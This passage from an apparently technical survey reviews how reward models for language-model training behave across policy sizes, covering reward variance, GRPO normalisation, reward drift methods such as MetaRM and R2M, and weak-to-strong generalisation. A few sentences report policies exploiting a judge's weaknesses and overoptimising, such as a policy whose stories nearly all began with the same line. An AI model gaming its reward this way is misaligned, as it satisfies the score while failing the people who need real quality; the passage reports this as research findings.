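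The *Nemotron-Cascade* results look similar. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 judges answers to difficult user requests, training raised the 8B policy's score from 71.7 to 89.9 and the 14B policy's from 76.9 to 93.1. The 14B policy gained fewer points than the 8B policy (16.2 compared with 18.2) but closed more of its remaining gap to 100 (70% compared with 64%). The paper lists the 14B policy's gain as 19.2, which doesn't match its own scores. On a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems, both policies closed about 25% of the gap. The pattern does not hold on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where the 8B policy closed 12% and the 14B policy 4%, but the training prompts had excluded mathematics.

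Limited room for improvement explains the GLM results less well. Before training, the 9B policy averaged about 32 on the three tests, so its gain of 4.4 points closed about 6.5% of the gap to 100. The 200B policy gained 1.9 points, which would be the same share only if it had started at about 71, probably too high for a 2024 model on these tests. However, the gap to 100 is a crude measure of room for improvement, because the last few questions a model still gets wrong are usually the hardest.

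#### Coarse scores

Lack of room and coarse scores can also make each other worse. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers has standard deviation s, and the reward model adds independent noise with standard deviation e. If both follow a normal distribution, keeping the best-scoring of 16 answers raises true quality by about

1.77 · s² / √(s² + e²).

With s = 1 and e = 1, the gain is 1.25. If a larger policy's answers are all fairly good, their quality varies less, and s might be 0.5. The gain then drops by about two-thirds, to 0.4. Even with a perfect reward model (e = 0), the gain would halve, from 1.77 to 0.88. A better reward model therefore can't prevent the decline, but it should increase the larger policy's gain by a greater proportion than the smaller policy's.

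The Qwen2.5 results partly support this. Replacing the 1.8B POLAR model with the 7B one increased the 7B policy's gain by 10% and the 32B policy's gain by 47%. But replacing the 8B Skywork model with the 27B one increased both gains by about the same proportion (38% and 35%). The decline under the 200B GLM reward model is also weak evidence against coarseness as the main cause. That reward model was as large as the largest policy, but size alone doesn't guarantee fine discrimination.

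#### Systematic errors

Hou and colleagues suspect inaccurate rewards, which could mean noise or systematic error. The clearest evidence against systematic error comes from Gao and colleagues, whose larger policy peaked at the same KL divergence as the smaller one, with the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The 72B NVIDIA reward model made both policies worse at following strict formal instructions, partly because it encouraged qualities that conflict with such constraints. Here, too, the larger policy did not fare worse, as the 14B policy fell by 13.6 points on the IFEval benchmark and the 8B policy by 20.8.

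The early peak under the thinking judge fits the systematic-error explanation much better. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but note that they can't identify the mechanism from their curves. Their gold model also has weaknesses. When a 4B policy trained with the 4B answer-only judge reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A gold model that rates such stories highly may also miss other errors in the smaller judge.

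On balance, lack of room to improve explains much of the decline, and it is the only explanation that fits the gains across several reward models without further assumptions. Researchers could test the other explanations more directly by having one reward model rank pairs of answers from policies of each size and checking its rankings against trusted labels. If accuracy fell as policies grew, the reward model would be part of the cause. None of these studies reports that measurement.

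### A large reward model with a small policy

A larger reward model usually trains a small policy better, but the advantage is modest and depends on the task. Hou and colleagues trained a 9B policy with either a 9B or a 32B reward model, both trained on the same data. With four sampled answers per prompt, the 9B reward model raised the policy's average on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3, and the 32B one raised it to 53.5. Sampling 16 answers per prompt halved the gap, with averages of 53.0 and 53.6. The larger reward model did better on mathematics, science and code, but in the 16-answer runs it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 71.4 to 69.4, while the smaller one lowered it only to 71.1.

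The small reward model also had a clear advantage on the non-reasoning parts of AlignBench, a Chinese chat benchmark. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the human comparisons, but they didn't test this by, for example, training both reward models on cleaner labels. Their suggestion agrees with the WorldPM study's finding that performance on subjective preferences showed no clear trend with size.

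In creative writing, larger judges helped even when they were bigger than the policy. The 4B policy of Raychev and colleagues peaked at 1488 with a 4B answer-only judge, 1549 with an 8B one and 1719 with a 14B one. With thinking judges, the gains were less regular, and the policy peaked slightly higher with the 8B judge (1507) than with the 14B one (1451). The researchers fitted a simple formula to 16 combinations of policy, judge size and judge type. For answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size added about 176 Elo points and doubling the judge's size added about 136. These figures come from one small set of runs and may not hold for other sizes.

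Suppose a developer has 12 billion parameters to split between the policy and the judge. With answer-only judging, an 8B policy with a 4B judge did better than a 4B policy with an 8B judge (1645 against 1513, averaging each run's five best ratings). With thinking judges, the 4B policy with the 8B judge did better, by 1488 to 1402. Splits with the same total can still need different amounts of compute, because a thinking judge writes out its reasoning for every comparison.

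The thinking judges were also more accurate on human-written stories, yet policies trained with them were rated lower in seven of eight matched settings. That ranking may depend on the gold model, which is itself an answer-only model. When Raychev and colleagues had a different 235B model compare the best stories from two of the settings, it chose the answer-only side in just 42 of 80 comparisons.

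Dou and colleagues found that a small reward model can outperform a much larger one. They used their POLAR models and the 72B WorldPM model to train four policies of 7 to 32 billion parameters. POLAR-7B produced a better policy than WorldPM in all four cases, by 2.1 to 6.7 points on the average of 20 benchmarks. The largest difference was with Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 47.4 and reached 56.3 with POLAR-7B and 49.6 with WorldPM. The 1.8B POLAR model also beat WorldPM on all four policies.

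Unlike an ordinary reward model, POLAR first learns to recognise whether two answers come from the same language model. In this stage, each example contains two answers from one model and a third from another, and POLAR learns to give the matching pair a higher score. It then learns from human rankings of three answers, using the best one as a reference. When POLAR is used to train a policy, it scores each new answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt, whereas WorldPM scores answers without a reference.

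The researchers removed these advantages one at a time and trained an 8B InternLM3 policy, which started at 56.5:

| Reward model | Policy's average after training |
| --- | --- |
| POLAR, 7B | 63.2 |
| POLAR, 7B, without pre-training | 60.8 |
| Ordinary reward model, 7B | 59.7 |
| Ordinary reward model, 1.8B | 57.6 |
| WorldPM, 72B | 60.5 |

Without the special pre-training and the reference answers, the 7B model falls slightly behind WorldPM. Among ordinary reward models, larger ones still produced better policies, but going from 7B to 72B added less than a point. The models also had different training data, so the difference may not come from size.

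The reference answers alone don't explain POLAR's success, since training the same policy to imitate them directly left its score at 56.4, almost exactly where it started. But the need for a good reference answer to every training prompt limits what the result implies about reuse. Such answers are easy to get when a stronger model can write them, but much harder when the policy being trained is already the strongest model available.

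## Why a reward model can suit one policy and fail another

The public reward model with the highest benchmark score, which is usually where a developer starts, is a sensible choice for best-of-n sampling but can be a very bad one for reinforcement learning. In one comparison of 17 reward models, the three with the highest benchmark scores trained an 8B policy about as poorly as two that the researchers had spoiled on purpose. This is partly because of where the reward model comes from and partly because of how widely its scores vary across the answers a particular policy writes, which changes as the policy trains.

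### Lineage and prompts

Malik and colleagues made this comparison by testing both uses of a reward model on the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. This is an open model made by giving Llama 3.1 8B a first stage of instruction training. For the best-of-n test, the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked the one it scored highest. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they picked. The team had also tried stronger policies, but these got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference.

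The second test used PPO to train the policy with 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Tuning the same starting model with direct preference optimization instead raises its average to 60.3. That tuning used the preference data that most of these reward models learned from, which also supplied the PPO prompts. The table groups the reward models by origin, with the number in each group in brackets.

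| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built on Tulu, trained on the PPO prompts (9) | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts (2) | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3) | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately bad (3) | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

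In the first group, a 19-point gap on the benchmark led to a difference of about one point after PPO. The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the best benchmark scores and made the best picks, yet the highest-scoring one improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Lowering the penalty for moving away from the reference model did not close the gap.

Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training, so the mismatch in lineage was small. Two reward models built on Tulu's final checkpoint, which had been through reinforcement learning, brought the policy to 59.8 and 59.9, so an exact match wasn't necessary.

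The Llama-based reward models seem able to judge Tulu's answers, since in the best-of-16 test they picked better answers than any of the Tulu-based ones did (though the best-of-16 and PPO tests used different sets of benchmarks). Their poor performance with PPO is therefore probably due to something that PPO needs and best-of-n doesn't. PPO uses the size of the score differences as well as their order, and it moves the policy towards answers that the starting policy rarely wrote. If these runs also started PPO's value function from a copy of the reward model, as in InstructGPT, a badly matched starting point could explain some of the poor performance. The experiment doesn't show which of these possibilities is right.

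The effect of prompts is also uncertain, because the amount and source of the data differed too. The two reward models in the second row learned from Skywork's 80,000 comparisons, while Tulu's collection has 270,000. Still, the policy reached 60.4 with a reward model trained on both collections, so it appears that adding the right prompts was enough and that the extra Skywork data did no harm.

All 17 reward models had 8 billion parameters, like the policy, so the experiment varies lineage and data but provides no evidence about the effect of size. It includes only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units for the model. Mixing tokenizers is awkward to implement, so the experiment excludes every reward model built on Qwen or Gemma.

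A reward model can work for a policy from another model family. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, used an 8B Skywork reward model built on Llama to train two policies. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that can correct for answer length, the win rate of a 3B Qwen policy rose from 15.5% to 21.9%, and that of an 8B Llama policy from 22.9% to 28.4%. The Qwen policy gained slightly more, despite its different family and much smaller size. A shared lineage seems to help more in some setups than in others, and nobody has established when it is essential. Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and rerun it on their own checkpoint, which takes compute but no new labels.

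### Reward variance

Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the reward model's scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always the best choice for it. In reinforcement learning, however, a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be nearly useless for training the policy.

What matters there, besides accuracy, is reward variance. For a prompt x, a policy π and a reward model r, it is

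Var(x) = average of (r(x, y) − m)², where m is the average of r(x, y),

and both averages run over answers y that π produces. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn independently. Answers that the policy almost never writes hardly affect it, however extreme their scores. So reward variance is a property of a reward model and a policy together, and the same reward model can have a high variance with one policy and a low one with another.

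If a policy is equally likely to write either of two answers and the reward model scores them 0.2 and 0.8, the variance of the reward is 0.09. If the scores are 0.80 and 0.82 instead, the variance is only 0.0001, although the ranking and accuracy are the same. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the average reward fastest. With two answers, the gradient's size is p(1 − p) times the score difference, where p is the probability of the better answer. The initial gradient is therefore 0.15 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, which is 30 times smaller.

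Razin and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

C · V^(−1/3).

The bound holds for both the reward model's own score and the true reward. If the variance V falls from 0.09 to 0.0001, a factor of 900, the minimum time grows by a factor of about 9.7, the cube root of 900. The real slowdown can be larger.

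C depends on the required gain, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. Because the last factor differs between networks, the theorem is a fairly safe way to compare two reward models for one policy, but a developer can't tell whether a small or a large policy will learn faster just by measuring V for each.

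The proof starts from an earlier result about models that, like language models, use the softmax function to turn scores for each possible next word into probabilities. For these models, low reward variance forces the gradient to be small. Since a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly during training, the proof adds a new step showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The gradient therefore can't grow fast, so the parameters stay close to their starting values, and no measure of reward can change much in the meantime.

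A further theorem shows that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The accurate model is slow because it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate model ranks nearly all pairs of answers wrongly, but it gives one good answer a much higher score, so the policy soon learns to write that answer.

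The other theorem is more relevant to reuse. Suppose A and B are both good answers. One reward model gives A a high score and every other answer the same low score, and a second does this with B as the high-scoring answer. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B learns quickly from the first reward model but can take arbitrarily long to learn from the second. The reverse holds for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never A. All the policies start with the same average true reward, so differences in starting quality can't explain the result. Both theorems assume a simplified policy with one adjustable number for each possible answer, and an exact gradient, whereas real training estimates the gradient from samples.

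The construction is extreme, but a larger policy could produce a milder version of it. If the larger policy's answers are more alike in quality, a reward model that gives a small policy's answers widely different scores may give the larger policy's answers similar scores. The larger policy would then learn slowly.

#### The experiments

To test the link between variance and learning speed, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B Pythia policy on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others on different mixtures of the policy's answers and other models' answers. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but little variance. Before training the policy, they put all the reward models on a common scale.

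The squeezed reward model had a variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained ones, and it raised the true reward much more slowly. The increase in true reward after one pass over the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Early in training, some of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.26. They lost this advantage with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

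These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which was built to have high accuracy and low variance. Among the five ordinary ones, variance on the policy's answers rose from 0.31 to 0.63 as accuracy on them rose from 59% to 66%. A developer who trains a reward model on the policy's own answers may well get both high accuracy and high variance. The experiment is convincing evidence that low variance can make an accurate reward model train a policy poorly, but weaker evidence of how often this happens with ordinary reward models.

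A second experiment paired each of several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, which had 2 to 8 billion parameters and scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on the first RewardBench. The reward model that produced the highest true reward varied from policy to policy and was not always the most accurate one. The 2B model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance with every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with it. The policies had at most about 3 billion parameters, so they covered a narrow range of sizes.

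### Normalising the scores

Multiplying every score by the same number may not help when scores are too close together. Multiplying by 10 increases the variance by a factor of 100, but using one multiplier for all prompts acts much like raising the learning rate. When the variance is low, the true gradient is close to zero, so an estimate from a few sampled answers may be mostly noise, and the multiplier enlarges the noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change the pattern of results.

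GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular alternative to PPO, rescales scores separately for each prompt. It samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the two-answer example, scores of 0.80 and 0.82 become −1 and +1, and so do scores of 0.2 and 0.8. This solves the problem of a weak training signal, provided that the 0.02 difference in scores reflects a real difference in quality.

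*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. If the noise is large compared with the real differences within a group of responses, dividing by the group's standard deviation scales meaningless differences up to the size of real ones. Removing the division improved results with dense, noisy scores like those from reward models, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

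*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a formula for the damage. With K sampled answers to a prompt, the error in GRPO's estimate of the gradient has a floor proportional to

1 / (K · Var(x)).

Other things equal, the drop from 0.09 to 0.0001 raises this floor by a factor of 900, and the developer would need 900 times as many samples to bring it back down.

The effect can be strong enough to make training fail. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes a search system whose rewards carried sampling noise with a variance of about 0.00001, too small to matter in itself. When all the answers in a group deserved the same reward, GRPO scaled this noise up to a variance of 1, so it reinforced or penalised answers at random. Training failed, but recovered when the researchers normalised rewards across the whole batch of prompts, which kept the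 noise small relative to real differences in reward. *Part I* (2025), a study of training tricks for reasoning models, also found that training is more stable without the division when nearly all the rewards in a group are the same.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation can also change what the policy learns, even without noise. *GradAlign* (2026) proves this with a policy that has three equally likely answers. Suppose they score 0, 0.1 and 1, and GRPO samples them in pairs. After the division, every pair with different scores becomes −1 and +1, so only the order of the scores matters. The middle answer gets +1 against the lowest and −1 against the highest, so on average its probability doesn't change. Without the division, training would lower its probability, because 0.1 is well below the average score of 0.37.

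Normalising therefore fixes the step size, but the reward model still gives little reliable information about how this policy's answers differ. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces sampling noise, but it can't correct a reward model that consistently scores the worse of two close answers higher. For that, the developer needs a reward model that separates the policy's typical answers better. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to leave a wider margin between preferred and rejected answers.

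### When the policy drifts

A reward model that fits the starting policy can stop fitting it during training, because the policy keeps changing while the reward model usually stays fixed. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked this in a 7B Llama 2 policy. At several points during PPO, they sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and recorded the difference between the answers' reward scores. The differences shrank as training went on, and most were close to zero by the end. Since the average squared difference is twice the reward variance, this means the variance fell during training.

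The team concludes that the reward model was losing its ability to tell answers apart. That is probably part of the explanation, but the answers also became more alike. PPO raised repetitiveness for one set of prompts from 0.07 to 0.47 on the team's own measure. A good reward model should give nearly identical answers nearly identical scores. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to ask people whether they still see a difference between the answers.

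The straightforward remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, but that means paying for labels again. The team's method, MetaRM, reuses the old comparisons instead. It first adjusts a temporary copy of the reward model so that its scores for unlabelled answers from the current policy spread further apart. It then uses this copy to calculate the usual loss on the old human comparisons, and applies the resulting gradient to the original reward model. This gives more weight to old comparisons when training on them also helps the model separate the new answers.

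The developer can repeat the cycle of adapting the reward model and training the policy. GPT-4 judged the results on 100 prompts per task, and the table shows how often it preferred the trained policy to the policy before any preference training. Many of the other comparisons were ties.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 64% | – |
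| Helpfulness | 39% | 62% | 73% | 67% | – |
| Summaries | 51% | 55% | 67% | 78% | 72% |

Against ordinary PPO, the best round won 65% of helpfulness comparisons and lost 5%. On summaries, it won 62% and lost 31%. The drop in the last round is within the margin of error for any single task, but it appeared in all three, and human judges saw it too. One would expect this drop because the method adds no new information about what people want. Its first step rewards any spread in the scores, whether or not the better answer scores higher. Only the old comparisons correct for this, and they become less relevant with every round.

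R2M, which Huang and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states. These are lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text, and they encode information about the text so far. R2M passes the hidden states for each answer to the reward model through a small added attention layer. After every update of the policy, it also updates this layer and the final scoring layer, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen. This adds little overhead.

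For training data, R2M takes the answers with the highest and lowest scores in each group and treats them as a new comparison. A second term in the loss pushes the scores within a group apart, because the team also found that reward models gave nearly identical scores late in training. With an 8B Llama policy, the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows:

| Training method | Win rate |
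| --- | --- |
| No preference training | 22.9% |
| Frozen reward model | 28.4% |
| Updates to the scoring layer only | 31.0% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M without the term that spreads scores | 32.3% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |

The noise result is good evidence that the hidden states carry useful information. The gain for the 3B Qwen policy was smaller, from 21.9% to 24.8%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% in the Qwen runs and 78.6% in the Llama runs. This is somewhat surprising, since R2M learns from its own judgments. A reward model that overrates long answers would tend to pick a long answer as the winner, and training on that choice would reinforce the error. The accuracy figures suggest that this kind of reinforcement wasn't the main effect here, but the training and test prompts came from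 the same dataset, and a less accurate starting reward model might do worse.

With R2M, a developer can reuse the frozen part of the reward model across policies of different sizes, but has to train the added layer again for each new policy. That layer has to match the width of the policy's hidden states and learn to interpret them. In the tests, connecting it without training gave a win rate of 24.4%, which was worse than leaving it out.

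### When an imperfect reward model still speeds up learning

A mismatched reward model can still reduce the number of human labels needed if the developer uses it only as a starting point. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025, a different group from the R2M team) analyze when this works in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* In their setting, the developer has several existing reward models of unknown quality and can also buy human comparisons during training. The aim is to get close to the best policy with as few comparisons as possible.

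The central idea is coverage. A policy π covers the best policy π* well if it often writes the answers that π* would write. Coverage matters because comparisons of those answers are the ones worth collecting. The coverage coefficient is the average of π*(y) / π(y) over answers y drawn from π*. It equals 1 when the two policies are identical, and higher values mean worse coverage. Suppose π* writes answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time. A policy that writes each answer half the time has a coefficient of 1.64. A policy that writes A only 1% of the time has a coefficient of about 81, and a developer who collects comparisons from it will rarely see A.

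Nobody knows π* in advance, so coverage is impossible to measure directly. Huang and colleagues prove that it is tied to something a developer can estimate. Let J be the true average reward minus the charge for moving away from the reference model, with β as the price. Then

coverage coefficient ≤ 1 + κ · (J(π*) − J(π)) / β.

A policy that does nearly as well as the best policy must also cover the best policy well. The number κ depends only on the range of possible rewards divided by β. An old reward model is therefore worth using if the policy it leads to has a high true value, regardless of the reward model's benchmark accuracy. That policy also depends on the reference model, so the same reward model can be a good starting point for one reference model and a poor one for another.

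The result depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Without it, the best policy always writes the answer with the highest reward. Another policy could always write a slightly worse answer and have nearly the same value without ever producing the best one. The penalty rules out policies like these, which put all their probability on one answer.

The bound's strength depends heavily on β. If rewards range from 0 to β, κ is about 9.3, and a policy whose value falls short by a tenth of β has a coefficient of at most 1.9. If the range is ten times β, κ is about 485 million and the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. The inequality is more useful for explaining why value and coverage are linked than for calculating how many labels to buy.

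The algorithm built on this idea collects some of its comparisons through ordinary online learning. For the rest, it uses whichever policy has the highest estimated value, choosing among those that the old reward models lead to and one trained on all the comparisons collected so far. If there are W old reward models and the best one's policy has a shortfall of Δ, the old reward models provide most of the benefit until the number of comparisons reaches roughly W²/Δ². After that, the policy trained on the new comparisons is more useful. With four reward models and a shortfall of 0.1, the formula gives 1,600 comparisons, leaving out constants that could be large. Halving the shortfall quadruples that number.

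In a small experiment, Huang and colleagues trained an 80-million-parameter T5 model to summarise news articles, using a reward model derived from an 8B Llama model in place of human judges. The old, imperfect rewards were two standard measures of similarity to a reference summary and the probabilities that two larger T5 models (250 and 770 million parameters) gave to each summary. A simplified version of the algorithm chose among these rewards by testing which one led to summaries that most often beat those of the current policy. After three rounds, the resulting policy won 54% of comparisons against one trained without any old rewards. It did about as well as a policy that relied on the best old reward throughout (50.6%), although the algorithm was not given the best reward in advance.

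By the third round, none of the old rewards led to summaries that beat the policy's own, and the algorithm stopped using them. The largest source model had nearly ten times as many parameters as the policy. When a small model's rewards are reused for a larger policy, they will probably stop helping sooner, and a developer could use the same win-rate test to tell when to stop relying on them.

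## Training a larger reward model on a smaller one's judgements

A developer with a small reward model who wants a larger one can have the small model label new comparisons and train the larger model on those labels. The larger model might learn to copy the smaller one, including its mistakes. It might instead outperform the smaller one, because it already represents more of what makes an answer good and the labels only need to bring this out. With ordinary training on preferences, the larger model improves on the smaller one only slightly. Specialised methods have done far better, but mostly with small models and on the data that researchers used to develop the methods.

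Researchers call this weak-to-strong training. It makes most sense for scalable oversight, where nobody can supply better labels. A developer who still has the comparisons used to train the small reward model can train the larger one on them directly.

### The procedure and how to score it

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the standard experiment, which has four steps:

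1. Train a small model, the teacher, on true labels. For a reward model, these are usually human choices.
2. Have the teacher label comparisons that it did not see in training.
3. Train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do with good supervision.

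The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Each term is a model's accuracy on new comparisons with true labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right, the student 61% and the ceiling model 70%. The student has gained 1 of a possible 10 points, so its PGR is 0.1, or 10%. A student that matches its teacher gets 0, one that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative value.

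A high PGR doesn't prove that the student learned much from the labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a 0.6B model to label general-knowledge questions for a 14B model. The teacher answered 52.6% of the questions correctly, while the student answered 79.4% before any extra training and 87.0% after training on true labels. By the formula above, the student already has a PGR of 0.78 before it trains on any of the teacher's labels. They instead measure recovery from the student's initial score, which avoids this problem, but their percentages can't be compared with PGR.

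### Ordinary training recovers little on preferences

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4 whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested the models on 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

On the language benchmarks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Results were worst on the ChatGPT comparisons, where PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the student was only somewhat larger than the teacher.

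Part of the problem is that training rewards the student for copying its teacher. With unlimited data and a student able to fit every label, ordinary training would end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. In the experiments, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some errors. When a student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on the ChatGPT comparisons often rose and then fell well before it had seen all the training data once. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises examples it has seen many times.

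Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that moment required true labels, so a developer with only weak labels can't do it.

#### Attempts to improve it

Model size can be increased gradually, by training a slightly larger model on the smallest model's labels, then using that model to label data for the next. With two intermediate models, this clearly helped on chess, where PGR fell as the size gap between teacher and student grew. It made no difference on the ChatGPT comparisons in preliminary experiments. PGR was low there even for small gaps, so splitting a large step into smaller ones had little benefit.

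Another method adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they differ from the teacher's. On the language benchmarks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student.

Burns and colleagues improved results on the ChatGPT comparisons by adding a stage of training before the student learned from the weak labels. They trained the student to predict the text of all the prompts and answers in the comparisons, ignoring which answers people had preferred. This generative fine-tuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought PGR to 30–40%.

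The likely explanation is that the student became more familiar with how assistants answer, which made differences in quality easier to detect. But people or stronger models had written some of the answers, so the student may have learned what good answers look like from the text itself. A developer whose answers all come from weaker models might gain less.

The study leaves open why preferences were so much harder than the language benchmarks. It measured only the reward models' accuracy and trained no policy with them, so a student with a decent PGR could still be prone to overoptimisation. Small models may also make different mistakes from people, so the results are only a rough guide to human supervision.

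### Why a student can beat its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student must improve on its teacher. Their theorem covers models that predict a number, such as a quality score, and it measures error as the average squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's after training. The theorem is

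student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

So the more of its teacher's labels the student fails to reproduce, the larger its guaranteed improvement.

Suppose a teacher's score is the true quality of an answer plus two unrelated errors, which give it an average squared error of 0.25. One error is a bonus for length, which contributes 0.15. The other depends on odd details of wording and contributes 0.10. The student can represent quality and length, but nothing it can represent is related to the odd details. When it is trained to match the teacher, it therefore learns the length bonus but not the wording error. Its average squared difference from the teacher's scores is 0.10, and its own error is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The student is more accurate than the teacher but equally biased towards long answers.

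The proof is geometric and treats every possible scoring function as a point. The squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their functions. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the reachable point closest to the teacher. The proof assumes that the true scoring function is also reachable, and that the reachable set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

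The teacher, student and truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the teacher, but it is already as close as it can get. The square of the side opposite such an angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. That side runs from teacher to truth, so the teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

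The proof also assumes that the student finds the exact closest point, as if it had unlimited labels. Charikar and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem, which also allows for a true function that the student can't quite represent. This adds error terms to the inequality, which shrink as the number of labels grows and the student's representation improves. In their experiments on synthetic data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit.

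#### How far the theorem applies to reward models

The set of functions that training can reach is convex if the developer freezes the network and trains only its final linear layer. Training a reward model usually changes much more of the network, and the set is then not convex. The theorem also requires training with squared error on numerical labels, while reward models learn from choices between two answers.

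*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which includes choosing between two answers. Misfit becomes a KL divergence between the student's predicted probabilities and the teacher's. But KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments, and the guarantee requires the student to minimise it with them in the opposite order from ordinary training.

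The direction of the cross-entropy loss matters most when the teacher is unsure. Suppose the teacher gives each answer a 50% chance of being better. Ordinary cross-entropy pulls the student towards 50%, even if the student can identify the better answer. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the roles of the student's and teacher's probabilities, so the loss for this pair is the same whatever the student predicts, and the teacher's uncertainty does not influence the student. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) derive a version of the misfit result that does not need convexity in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, and they report that including reverse cross-entropy consistently improved their students.

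A more basic difficulty is that a large student may be able to reproduce a small teacher exactly, in which case the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement. Any gain then has to come from the student copying the teacher incompletely, because its data is limited or training stops early. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, which gives some reason for optimism. The errors of smaller models seem to be hard for pretrained models to learn from limited data.

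Research on very simple networks supports this view that learning the task competes with copying the errors. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), a small nonlinear image network learns from a linear one. When data is plentiful, the student first corrects some of the wrong labels, but further training can then make its performance worse. This resembles the rise and fall in accuracy on the ChatGPT comparisons.

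Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how large the gain can be in networks with one layer of fixed random features. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. For other stopping times and tasks, the improvement is smaller or disappears. These networks are far simpler than a language model, so the calculation doesn't predict the PGR of a real reward model.

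A larger model is not always a suitable student for a smaller one. In one experiment with very little pretraining data, Charikar and colleagues found that the smaller network learned a better representation than the larger one. When the larger network was trained on the smaller one's outputs, it ended up less accurate than its teacher.

### Methods that recover more

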